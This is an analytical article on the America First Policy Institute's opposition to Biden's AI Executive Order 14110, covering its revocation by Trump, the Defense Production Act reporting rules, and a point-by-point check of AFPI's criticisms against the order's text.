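# The America First Policy Institute's opposition to Biden's AI executive order (14110)

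## The Biden order, its revocation and the America First Policy Institute

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded in 2021 by former officials of the first Trump administration, holds that the order burdened developers and weakened American leadership in AI, and it has welcomed the revocation. Americans for Prosperity (AFP), which also opposed the order, is a separate group.

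Both presidents named American leadership as their goal. Biden wrote in *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) that leadership also means pioneering the "systems and safeguards needed to deploy technology responsibly". Trump's replacement, Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), commits the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and treats some of Biden's policies as barriers to it. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether federal testing, reporting and civil rights work help a country to lead in AI or hold its companies back.

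### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a document in which a president issues directives to shape policy. Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), that the Constitution does not address such orders and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. The authority nonetheless counts as an inherent part of the office.

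According to the Congressional Research Service report *Executive Orders*, an order has the force of law only if the president acts on a power that comes from the Constitution or that Congress has delegated. Most orders meet this requirement because they instruct the president's own agencies. To put duties on private companies, a president needs a statute that already grants the power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

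Orders are also easy to undo. A valid order stays in force until Congress, a court or a president voids or revokes it. As an example of how quickly policy can change, the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* notes that President George W. Bush revoked a 1993 order of President Bill Clinton's within weeks of taking office in 2001, and President Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009. A president could likewise revoke Biden's order at any time.

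### What Biden ordered

The Biden order opens with a statement of purpose, eight guiding principles and a long list of definitions. Sections 4 to 11 contain the instructions, with one section for each policy area. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions, which Biden assigned to over 50 federal entities. The table gives examples from each area.

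| Section | Policy area | Examples of what agencies had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | Write guidelines for testing AI; build tools to evaluate nuclear, biological and other threats |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | Speed up visas for AI specialists; give guidance on AI and patents; support small businesses |
| 6 | Worker support | Study the effects of AI on the labor market and ways to soften disruption |
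| 7 | AI bias and civil rights | Examine the use of AI in criminal justice and in public benefits |
| 8 | Consumer protection | Enforce existing law where AI harms consumers; identify missing powers |
| 9 | Privacy | Evaluate the risks in collecting, using and keeping personal data |
| 10 | Federal use of AI | Set rules for agencies' own AI systems; hire and train staff |
| 11 | International leadership | Work with allies on common principles and technical standards |

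By Harris and Jaikaran's count, safety and security is the order's largest area, with 27 requirements involving over 30 federal entities. Innovation and competition has 21 requirements involving 10 entities. To coordinate this work, Biden set up a White House AI Council of more than two dozen senior officials, led by the deputy chief of staff for policy.

Nearly all of the tasks fell to the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, had 270 days to produce guidelines and best practices for developing AI safely. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for financial institutions on AI and cybersecurity. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security had to run pilot projects that used AI to look for flaws in government software. Such work takes agencies time and money, but it does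 not in itself require private companies to do anything.

The order imposed few direct duties on companies, and the main one concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks.

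Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of such models report to the government their training plans, how they protected their models and their safety test results, and to make owners of very large computing clusters disclose the location and capacity of their machines. Biden based this reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act and set interim thresholds by computing power so that it would cover only the largest models and clusters.

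The order also addressed cloud companies, which rent out computing power. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024), a section-by-section summary, says Commerce had to propose regulations requiring American providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The order did not itself impose this requirement.

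Some of the order's tasks for agencies could also lead to binding rules for companies, however. Harris and Jaikaran list "regulation of industry" among the means by which the order was to work. Once the Department of Homeland Security had written AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, senior officials were to take steps to make them mandatory, in whole or in part. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a federal screening framework. By July 2024, the order had also led to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programs to AI systems, as Defense One (2024) reported. Biden encouraged independent regulators to act but set them no deadlines. Critics of the order's burden may therefore mean the few duties it created immediately or the larger number that agencies might have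 created later, and the evidence for each is different.

Two other parts of the order come up repeatedly in the later dispute. Section 4.6 deals with open-weight models, AI models whose learned parameters, or "weights", anyone can download and run. Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of these models and then report to him with recommendations. The fourth guiding principle ties AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights" and refers to an earlier Biden order on racial equity. Opponents, including AFPI, classify such aims as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

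### From the repeal pledge to the revocation

At a campaign rally in late 2023, within about two months of the order's signing, Trump promised to repeal it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, according to Defense One. The Republican Party (2024) also pledged repeal in its election platform, calling the order "dangerous" and saying that it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. The party instead supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The Republican National Committee's executive committee adopted the platform on 8 July 2024, and convention delegates adopted it on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*.

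The platform objects to the order on economic and ideological grounds but cites no provision of it to support either objection. Its passage on AI is two sentences long.

Trump kept the promise on his first day in office, 20 January. Section 2(ggg) of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", revokes Biden's AI order. It is one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda on the list, which also includes measures on COVID-19, clean cars and ethics rules for officials. In the preamble, Trump attacks DEI, open borders and "climate extremism". He gives no reason specific to AI, and the document mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order.

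The administration gave its reasons three days later, on 23 January, when Trump issued a replacement order calling for a new AI strategy and a review of what agencies had done under Biden's instructions. The White House published a fact sheet alongside it, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). The fact sheet takes much of its language directly from the platform, including the description of Biden's order as "dangerous" and the claim that it "hinders AI innovation". It adds a more specific charge, that Biden had set "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI".

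The fact sheet wrongly lists the revocation of the Biden order as the first item under "Today's executive order". Executive Order 14148 had already revoked it on Monday 20 January, and section 5 of the replacement order refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025) on 24 January treated the revocation and the replacement order as separate events. The error probably comes from section 1 of the replacement order, which says in general terms that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

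The guidance and rules that agencies had issued while the order was in force remained in effect after its revocation until officials changed them, so both of Trump's January orders set up reviews. In Executive Order 14148, he told the directors of his domestic and economic policy councils to examine actions taken under all 78 revoked documents. In the replacement order, he assigned the AI material to his advisers on science, AI and national security, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

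### The institute

AFPI was by then closely tied to the new government. Linda McMahon, Larry Kudlow and Brooke Rollins had announced its launch on 13 April 2021, less than three months after Trump left office. The founding press release, *McMahon, Kudlow, Rollins Launch America First Policy Institute* (Rollins, 2021), describes the institute's purpose as research and policy recommendations "to advance the America First agenda". Rollins, who had run Trump's Domestic Policy Council, became president and chief executive. Kudlow had led the National Economic Council. The institute was large for a new think tank, with 35 people and a first-year budget of $20 million, according to *Trump alumni launch largest post-administration group* (Axios, 2021). It is a tax-exempt nonprofit, and a sister organization, America First Works, handles political campaigning.

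During Biden's term AFPI produced policy papers and employed veterans of the first Trump administration, to the point where Axios' *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* (2025) called it "something of an administration in waiting". Many of those people went into government in 2025. Rollins became Secretary of Agriculture, as USDA's *Brooke L. Rollins* confirms, and McMahon became Secretary of Education. Pam Bondi, who had chaired AFPI's litigation center, became Attorney General. ABC News (2025) listed others with AFPI ties whom Trump had chosen for senior posts:

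- Lee Zeldin, for the Environmental Protection Agency
- Scott Turner, for Housing and Urban Development
- Doug Collins, for Veterans Affairs
- Matthew Whitaker, for ambassador to NATO
- John Ratcliffe, for the CIA
- Kash Patel, for the FBI

The America First Policy Institute's own list of former officers also includes all of them except Ratcliffe and Patel, who had belonged to the institute's American Security Team. Kevin Hassett and Keith Kellogg are on the list too.

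The institute's count is higher still. Sindelar (2026) wrote in a statement, *AFPI Marks Fifth Anniversary, Highlighting a Year of Action and Results*, that more than 96 AFPI alumni had entered the executive branch and that six of its leaders had joined the Cabinet. He also claimed that the administration had advanced or implemented nearly 91% of AFPI's policy agenda. That percentage is the institute's own assessment, and the statement doesn't explain how it was calculated.

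Bravender (2025) wrote in *Trump-aligned think tank announces new roster for 2nd term* that the administration had "depleted the group's ranks". On 13 March 2025, AFPI named replacements for its departed leaders in a press release, *AFPI Expands Leadership Team to Further Advance the America First Movement*. Greg Sindelar, head of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, became interim president and chief executive, a title he still held at the anniversary thirteen months later. David Bernhardt, Trump's first-term Interior Secretary, and Chad Wolf, his acting Homeland Security Secretary, became executive vice presidents. Kudlow stayed with the institute and is listed as chair of the board on its leadership page.

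People have also moved from the government to AFPI. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Litigator for Trump's Big Law Fights Decamps for MAGA Group* describes a "revolving door" in its report on Richard Lawson, a Justice Department official who returned to AFPI after less than a year in government. Because so many people move between the two, the institute's papers are a fair guide to opinion close to the White House. However, the shared personnel do not establish that AFPI played a part in the revocation of the Biden order, which Trump had publicly promised since 2023.

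AFPI built up its work on AI only after the revocation. According to Sindelar, its technology work in the early years concerned Big Tech and free speech. AFPI announced a dedicated AI team on 15 October 2025 in *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, became chair, and Yusuf Mahmood, a lawyer who had worked on AI policy in the Senate, became policy director. Dean Ball, who had been a senior adviser on AI in the Trump White House, joined as a fellow. Stewart said that the team took inspiration from the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. By September 2026, AFPI's AI page listed Michael Faulkender as chair.

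The team's first large product came out on 24 November 2025, when the America First Policy Institute (2025) announced "Winning the AI Race", a three-year, $10 million initiative. The institute also published its *America First AI Agenda* (2025) that day, which opened its emerging technology portfolio. The agenda cites Executive Order 14110 by number, although the order had been revoked ten months earlier, in a passage on the Biden administration's effect on the spread of American AI.

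## What the institute has said against the order

The November 2025 agenda is the earliest AFPI publication known to criticize the Biden order. Sixteen months earlier, however, a newspaper had reported that AFPI employees were helping to write a replacement for the order.

### The draft order of July 2024

During the week of the Republican convention, Trump's allies were preparing an executive order on AI for a possible second term, according to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024). The newspaper had seen a copy, which included a section titled "Make America First in AI". The draft called for a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". It would also have created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure systems from foreign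 adversaries. Trump's allies therefore accepted, as Biden did, that someone should evaluate AI models, but they wanted industry to lead the work.

The link to AFPI comes from a single anonymous source, who told The Washington Post that AFPI employees had been involved in the draft. The newspaper did not report how many took part or what they contributed. AFPI spokeswoman Hilton Beckham replied that the draft did not represent the institute's "official position" and that AFPI does not coordinate with any candidate or campaign. She said the draft was an example of the thousands of policy ideas AFPI receives every month. Her reply suggests that the document came from outside the institute, but in the newspaper's quotes she does not directly deny that employees had worked on it. Trump's campaign sent the newspaper a 2023 blog post saying that only announcements from Trump or his authorized staff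 were official.

The draft is therefore weak evidence of AFPI's views, and its wording doesn't establish who wrote it. The White House's January 2025 fact sheet used a similar phrase, but the similarity proves little because opponents of regulation use the word "burdensome" so often.

### No known criticism while the order was in force

AFPI appears to have published no criticism of the order in the almost fifteen months it was in force. Beckham made the only known AFPI statement from that period, and she took no position on the order. An interview or short press comment criticizing the order may exist, but the documented criticism dates from after that period.

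Americans for Prosperity also opposed the order, and its statements are easy to mistake for AFPI's because the two organizations have similar names. On the day of the signing, the group's James Czerniawski warned in *President Biden’s Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration’s Hostility* (2023) that the order risked "hamstringing AI's promise to improve our lives". When Trump revoked it, The Washington Times (2025) quoted the group calling Biden's order a "classic case of government overreach". The group also praised the revocation for preserving the limits of presidential emergency powers, an argument that AFPI makes neither in its agenda nor in its December 2025 paper on federal AI law. Within a week of the revocation, R Street Institute's *Trump’s New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden’s Bureaucratic Mess* said that the administration had "rightly hit the reset button".

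The most likely reason for AFPI's silence is that it had no dedicated AI team until October 2025. Once it had one, it commented promptly on new policy. On 12 December 2025, for example, *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework* (Mahmood, 2025) welcomed a new Trump order on state AI laws.

The timing of AFPI's criticism limits what it can show. AFPI did not publicly forecast that the order would slow developers, so there is no such forecast to check against events. By the time AFPI wrote, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, had already justified the revocation on the ground that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

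### The criticism since November 2025

The *America First AI Agenda* carries the most authority. It has no named author, and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) presents it as "the America First position on AI", written by a team of experts. It cites the order once, to support a claim that the Biden administration "kneecapped" the spread and adoption of American AI. AFPI bases this claim on Biden's treatment of open-weight models, global standards and AI's reliability, not on the cost of complying with the order.

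In *An America First Federal AI Framework*, published on 17 December 2025, Mahmood and Burtell (2025) credit Trump with "revoking the Biden Administration's burdensome AI executive order". The phrase appears in an opening list of his achievements, next to the AI Action Plan and the Stargate infrastructure initiative, and they do not explain why they call the order burdensome. The paper is about Executive Order 14365, Trump's order on state AI laws, and they argue that laws such as Colorado's are a burden because they cost developers money to comply with and push them to bias their models' outputs to avoid unequal effects on different groups. They do not extend this argument to the Biden order. The paper is signed, but Mahmood and Burtell write "AFPI holds" when they state its main position, so that position is also the institute's.

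In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief dated 31 March 2026, Mahmood, Cole Salvador and Jack Crovitz praised the administration for "repealing burdensome Biden-era regulations and DEI requirements" (Mahmood, 2026). The sentence does not name the order, and the plural "regulations" may include other measures, such as the export rule on advanced chips and models that Biden's officials issued a week before they left office. The brief's examples of DEI requirements come from documents other than the order.

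Two later texts make broader claims without mentioning Executive Order 14110. In May 2026, Mahmood (2026) urged the government in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* to reject the "safetyism" and "doomerism" of earlier approaches "that would have overregulated AI". AFPI has also reposted the opening of a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model* (Cfius is the federal committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks). According to the op-ed, the United States leads in AI because the Trump administration "removed red tape that was strangling the industry".

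In September 2026, twenty months after Biden's order was revoked, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) still listed "freeing" developers "from a burdensome regulatory regime" among the aims of its AI program. The word "burdensome" in an AFPI paper therefore doesn't necessarily refer to the order.

### The general argument

AFPI has not set out its case against the order step by step. Assembled from these documents, the argument runs as follows:

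1. The country that leads in AI will prosper and be secure, and countries that fall behind may come to depend on it.
2. Heavy regulation slows AI developers down.
3. If American developers slow down, China gains and could take the lead.
4. The Biden order was heavy regulation.
5. The president was therefore right to revoke it.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) makes its points about leadership, regulation and China in the agenda, where they concern AI policy in general. Only the claim that the Biden order was heavy regulation connects them to the order, and AFPI makes that claim mainly through the word "burdensome".

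The America First Policy Institute is concerned that if a rule delayed American companies by a few months, China would use the time to catch up. In the agenda, the institute warns that China "could lead in AI and control the 21st century", leaving Americans dependent on the Chinese Communist Party for systems crucial to their economy and security. According to the op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, losing the AI race would be worse than if Beijing had developed the internet thirty years ago.

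The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) uses nuclear power as an example of how regulation can make a country lose its lead. It writes that the environmentalist movement "devastated American nuclear energy dominance in the 1970s" and slowed economic growth, and it warns against applying the same "reflexive, anti-growth instincts" to AI. The comparison works only if opposition and regulation caused the nuclear industry's decline, and if the proposed rules for AI resemble the rules for reactors. AFPI doesn't argue for either claim and cites no source. Rising construction costs, slower growth in electricity demand and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident also hurt the industry. The rules also differ, since a nuclear plant needs a federal license before it can operate, whereas the Biden order's reporting requirement involved no license.

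AFPI also objects to governments leaving AI alone. Its agenda describes two "failing" approaches, onerous regulation and "blind optimism", by which it means speeding up AI "without any guardrails". Part of its reasoning is that the country needs people to adopt AI widely, and they won't do so until the technology deserves their trust. AFPI also lists harms it expects from unchecked development, including sexualized chatbots that reach children, political bias against conservatives and large-scale job losses. It cites a source for each of these three harms, but none in its paragraph on the dangers of overregulation.

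This second half of AFPI's position weakens the simplest version of its case, that regulation slows companies down. If some safeguards help the United States to lead, an opponent of the order has to show that Biden chose the wrong ones. Mahmood and Burtell offer a possible test, opposing laws that dictate a model's values or outputs but wanting to keep laws that protect children or inform the public. They apply this test to state laws and do not say whether the Biden order would pass it.

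AFPI does not dismiss the dangers that Biden cited. In the same essay in which he rejects "doomerism", Mahmood warns of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, and of large-scale malfunctions as AI agents take on more important work. The first two risks also appear in the order's definition of the models it covered.

### The evidence for each step

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) has good evidence that AI is economically important. In the agenda, it cites an estimate that spending on AI added more than a percentage point to US growth in the first half of 2025, as well as AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. It then makes the much larger claim that AI "will determine which nations prosper and which fall behind". The growth figure measures spending on building AI, so it is little evidence of what a country gains by being first. A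 country might also prosper by adopting AI that others had developed, and AFPI writes that having the best technology is "meaningless" if the economy can't widely adopt it. AFPI's fear of dependence on Beijing is a reason to care who supplies the AI, but it supports that fear with a scenario rather than data.

AFPI's concrete examples of regulation slowing developers lie outside the Biden order. Mahmood names energy permits and government purchasing rules as red tape that could squander the American lead. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his testimony to a House committee on competition with China on 16 April 2026, Mahmood (2026) said that observers widely attribute the coming shortage of power for AI to "burdensome state and federal regulations". He cites an AFPI paper and a Trump order on data center permits for this. Slow permitting may well hold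 back AI companies, but the problem is older than the Biden order, and revoking the order did not solve it.

AFPI's most detailed evidence is about China, and it only partly supports the case against the order. Mahmood told the committee that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, an average since 2023 calculated by the research group Epoch AI. He also cited an estimate that all Chinese entities together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. A seven-month lead is small enough for a delay of several months to matter, which supports AFPI. But Mahmood attributed the closeness of the race to theft and "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, an American developer, had reported more than 16 million exchanges with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Campaign to Steal and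 Sabotage American AI*, an AFPI issue brief from the same month, also says that Chinese developers have avoided falling "irrecoverably behind" by stealing and sabotaging American work. AFPI does not say in the testimony or the brief that American regulation helped China to keep up.

Epoch AI's figure also bears on the op-ed's claim that the United States leads because Trump removed red tape. American models were already ahead in 2023, before he had removed any. If the Biden order had slowed developers substantially, the gap might have narrowed while it was in force and widened afterward. Mahmood describes a consistent lag of a few months that continued into April 2026. This is a rough test, because companies that copy American models would trail by a similar margin whatever the US rules were. AFPI can't use the figures as evidence that the order did damage, though they don't show that it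 was harmless either.

AFPI's conclusion depends on the claim that the Biden order was itself heavy regulation, but this is the claim it supports least. Mahmood and Burtell do not estimate compliance costs, name a company that delayed a model, or identify which provision was burdensome. AFPI also does not make clear whether the order was already a burden or would have become one. "Burdensome" implies that companies were already bearing costs under the order, but when Mahmood writes that earlier approaches "would have overregulated AI", he describes rules still to come, as the White House did with "foreshadowed". AFPI would need evidence of what companies spent or postponed between October 2023 and January 2025 to show an existing burden, or evidence of the rules that agencies were preparing when Trump revoked the order to show a future one.

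## The criticisms checked against the order's text and effects

### Burden on developers

The America First Policy Institute called the order "burdensome" in December 2025 without discussing who had to report, what they had to send or how often. The size of the burden depends on these details, most of which are in the order's text and the Commerce Department's rulemaking documents.

Section 4.2(b) of the order set interim reporting thresholds, which Commerce could replace with its own. Developers had to report a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of a computing cluster had to report it if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

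A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations per parameter for each token of training data, a token being a word or part of a word. Two of the six come from running the token through the model, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The other four come from working out how to adjust the parameters afterward. For a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the calculation is:

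6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵

That is just under the general threshold, so the requirement would not have covered this very large model. Training on 17 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the developer would have had to report. A cluster exactly at the threshold for clusters would need about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice.

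Commerce first collected the information through a survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, it sent mandatory questions to companies that it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to its later notice in the Federal Register (2024). The Defense Production Act generally bars the government from publishing the answers. In September, the Commerce office in charge proposed to replace the survey with regular reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the earlier survey as a pilot. Under the proposed rule, reporting would have worked like this:

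1. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months.
2. The bureau would send questions about the company's training plans, security measures and safety tests.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

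In its Federal Register notice, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each. It also said the general threshold was higher than the computing power behind "all or virtually all models in use".

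These are forecasts by the agency that wanted the rule, and staff hours leave out other burdens, such as the risk that sensitive information leaks. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, warned that companies might have to hire compliance specialists and delay products, but conceded that "specific dollar amounts are not readily available". Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing-power thresholds to decide who must report. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can make a smaller model more capable. The bureau expected more companies to meet the thresholds as AI advanced, unless it raised them.

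The rule never took effect because Commerce issued no final version before Trump revoked the order. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from November 2024. The 2024 survey is therefore the only reporting Commerce is known to have required of developers under section 4.2.

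The charge that the order was burdensome is stronger when it rests on what might have followed from the order. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made this case to a House subcommittee in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024). He counted 136 separate deliverables in the order, including 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations, and argued that voluntary guidance can become binding in practice. For instance, if a company suffers a data breach, the FTC often looks at established best practices to decide whether the company acted unfairly. Courts could likewise use NIST's testing standards to decide whether a developer had been negligent. Chilson also warned that the order's definition of AI was broad enough to include search engines, insurance models and much other ordinary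 software.

Chilson describes how costs could grow, which AFPI's papers do not. But that growth would depend on later decisions by regulators and courts, few of which had been made by January 2025. The order scheduled work on making the infrastructure guidelines mandatory for late December 2024, four weeks before the revocation. The evidence therefore supports the White House's statement that the order "foreshadowed" an onerous regime better than it supports AFPI's claim that the order itself was burdensome.

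### The Defense Production Act

Some opponents argued that Biden had no power to demand the reports. No known AFPI text makes this argument, which other groups developed while the order was in force. Two weeks after the signing, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023) announced requests for government records on the use of "emergency powers". Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes then led 20 states in sending the Commerce Department a letter of objection, which Chilson dates to 2 February 2024.

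The critics begin with the purpose of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the government could obtain the goods it needed for defense. Presidents have typically used it to prioritize government orders or pay for new production capacity. Chilson argued that Biden was doing neither, since he demanded confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract. Chilson thought the new duties would, if anything, discourage production.

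Mehra also argues from the wording of Section 705 of the Act, which lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. Mehra accepts that this language is broad but argues that the information must still serve the Act's purpose of securing supplies for national defense. Mehra thinks the order fails this test because it deals with social harms such as fraud, bias and lost jobs. By the same standard, Mehra argues, Trump exceeded the Act when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic.

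Another objection, made by Senator Mike Rounds in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), was that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. This is the weakest of the legal arguments, because the Act isn't limited to emergencies. The passage Mehra quotes covers defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

Finally, Chilson and the attorneys general made the constitutional argument that only Congress could create such duties. Mehra suggested that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a statute as giving the executive branch power over matters of great economic or political importance unless Congress clearly said so. Courts have mostly used the doctrine against agency regulations, and Mehra said only that extending it to an executive order is "not inconceivable".

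Commerce gave the fullest defense in its Federal Register notice. Section 705 expressly allows "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base", and the department argued that AI developers now belong to that base. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products. To rely on the most advanced models, the government needs to know who makes them, how reliable they are and how well their developers protect them against sabotage. It also needs to know what an enemy could do with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to its long history of surveying defense industries.

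Democrats at the March 2024 hearing where Chilson testified applauded Biden for acting when Congress had failed to, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Congress's failure to act may be a good reason to want rules, but it doesn't give the president the legal power to make them.

The text of section 4.2 supports Commerce's position more than the critics acknowledge. Biden tied the reporting requirement to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense. The passages on social harms that Mehra quotes come from the order's opening sections, which introduce the whole document. The tests listed in section 4.2 concern biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and models that could copy themselves. The attorneys general also overstated the requirement when they described a "gatekeeping function",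 because developers needed no federal approval to train or release a model.

The critics have a stronger case about the length of the requirement. Biden asked for information "on an ongoing basis" and set no end date, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a study. No court ruled on the question before the revocation ended the requirement.

The Trump administration has since threatened to go further than Biden in applying the Act to AI. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drop limits on how customers could use them, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Lawfare noted that Biden had used only the Act's power to gather information, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use its core power to compel companies. Biden's use of the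 Act also made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the law doesn't apply to AI at all, so conservatives who warned in 2024 that he was setting a precedent had a point.

### Open-weight models

AFPI makes its own specific charges in the November 2025 agenda. It accuses the Biden administration of "attacking open-weight AI", of letting other governments take control of global AI standards, and of not backing "market-based solutions" to AI's reliability problems. It cites the order for all three but doesn't say which sections it means.

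Section 4.6, the part that deals directly with open-weight models, restricts nothing. Biden wrote there that publishing a model's weights can greatly help innovation but also creates "substantial security risks", since users may remove the safeguards. He ordered a public consultation on the dangers and the benefits to research, and on voluntary measures as well as regulation.

Developers of open-weight models had some reason to worry in late 2023, since regulation was among the options under consideration. Chilson told Congress that leading technologists, academics and investors had signed an open letter calling the order a threat to open-source software. The reporting requirement applied to both open and closed models, and a small team that released its work for free would find the paperwork harder to manage than a large company would. However, few small teams could afford to train a model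 using 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting.

The outcome removed most of that worry. In the report Biden had asked for, published in July 2024, Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks. AFPI's agenda, written sixteen months later, does not mention these conclusions.

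The agenda also proposes to help open-source developers by giving them computing power through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computers, data and models for researchers. In section 5.2 of the order, Biden told the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of that program within 90 days. So neither the order's text nor its effect supports the charge that it attacked open-weight AI.

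### Global standards and reliability

The criticism about global standards conflicts with section 11, in which Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to lead work with allies and standards bodies to "drive the development and implementation" of international AI standards. NIST's risk framework and the existing US standards strategy were to guide the work, so the starting point was American. NIST published its plan for the work in July 2024.

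AFPI might mean that Biden gave too much away in seeking agreement with other countries, but it doesn't make that case. It names no standard that the United States lost and no government that gained control of one. Section 11 of the order does call for "common regulatory and other accountability principles for foreign nations", and the opening principles promise to promote AI safety with other countries, "including our competitors". A critic could read these passages as inviting other countries to shape the rules for American companies.

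AFPI proposes standards that would help foreign businesses adopt American AI, while Biden put more weight on shared ways of managing risk. This difference does not mean that Biden's order gave up influence over standards. The results are also hard to judge, because Commerce's first progress report on the plan was due around 22 January 2025, two days after the order's revocation.

On reliability, AFPI accuses Biden only of failing to support "market-based" solutions, not of ignoring the problem. Section 4.1 of the order required NIST to write guidelines for safe and reliable AI "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards", and to help provide places where developers could test their systems. The guidelines were voluntary, and NIST released several of them in July 2024, including a guide to managing the risks of generative AI.

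AFPI does not define "market-based," so it is unclear whether this counts. Section 4.1 qualifies if the term means that companies choose whether to follow a standard, but less so if it means private insurance or certification, since the section offers little of either. Biden also wanted to use the government's purchasing to influence AI vendors. Section 10 calls for recommendations to agencies on independent checks of vendors' claims about their products and on incentives for vendors to keep improving those products.

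AFPI's own remedies are similar to those in section 4.1. It proposes government funding for research on reliability and "voluntary guidance on reliability, attributability, and trustworthiness of AI agents". Its disagreement with the section may therefore be about emphasis or how well NIST did the work, but the agenda discusses neither.

### Equity and DEI

The order's text gives more support to AFPI's complaint about DEI than to its other charges. In the fourth guiding principle, Biden promises "rigorous regulation" to keep AI from deepening discrimination. Section 7 then gives agencies the work:

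- The Department of Labor had to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring.
- The Department of Housing and Urban Development had to explain how tenant-screening software can break fair housing law.
- The Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan for the use of automated systems in public benefits, covering whether they "achieve equitable and just outcomes".

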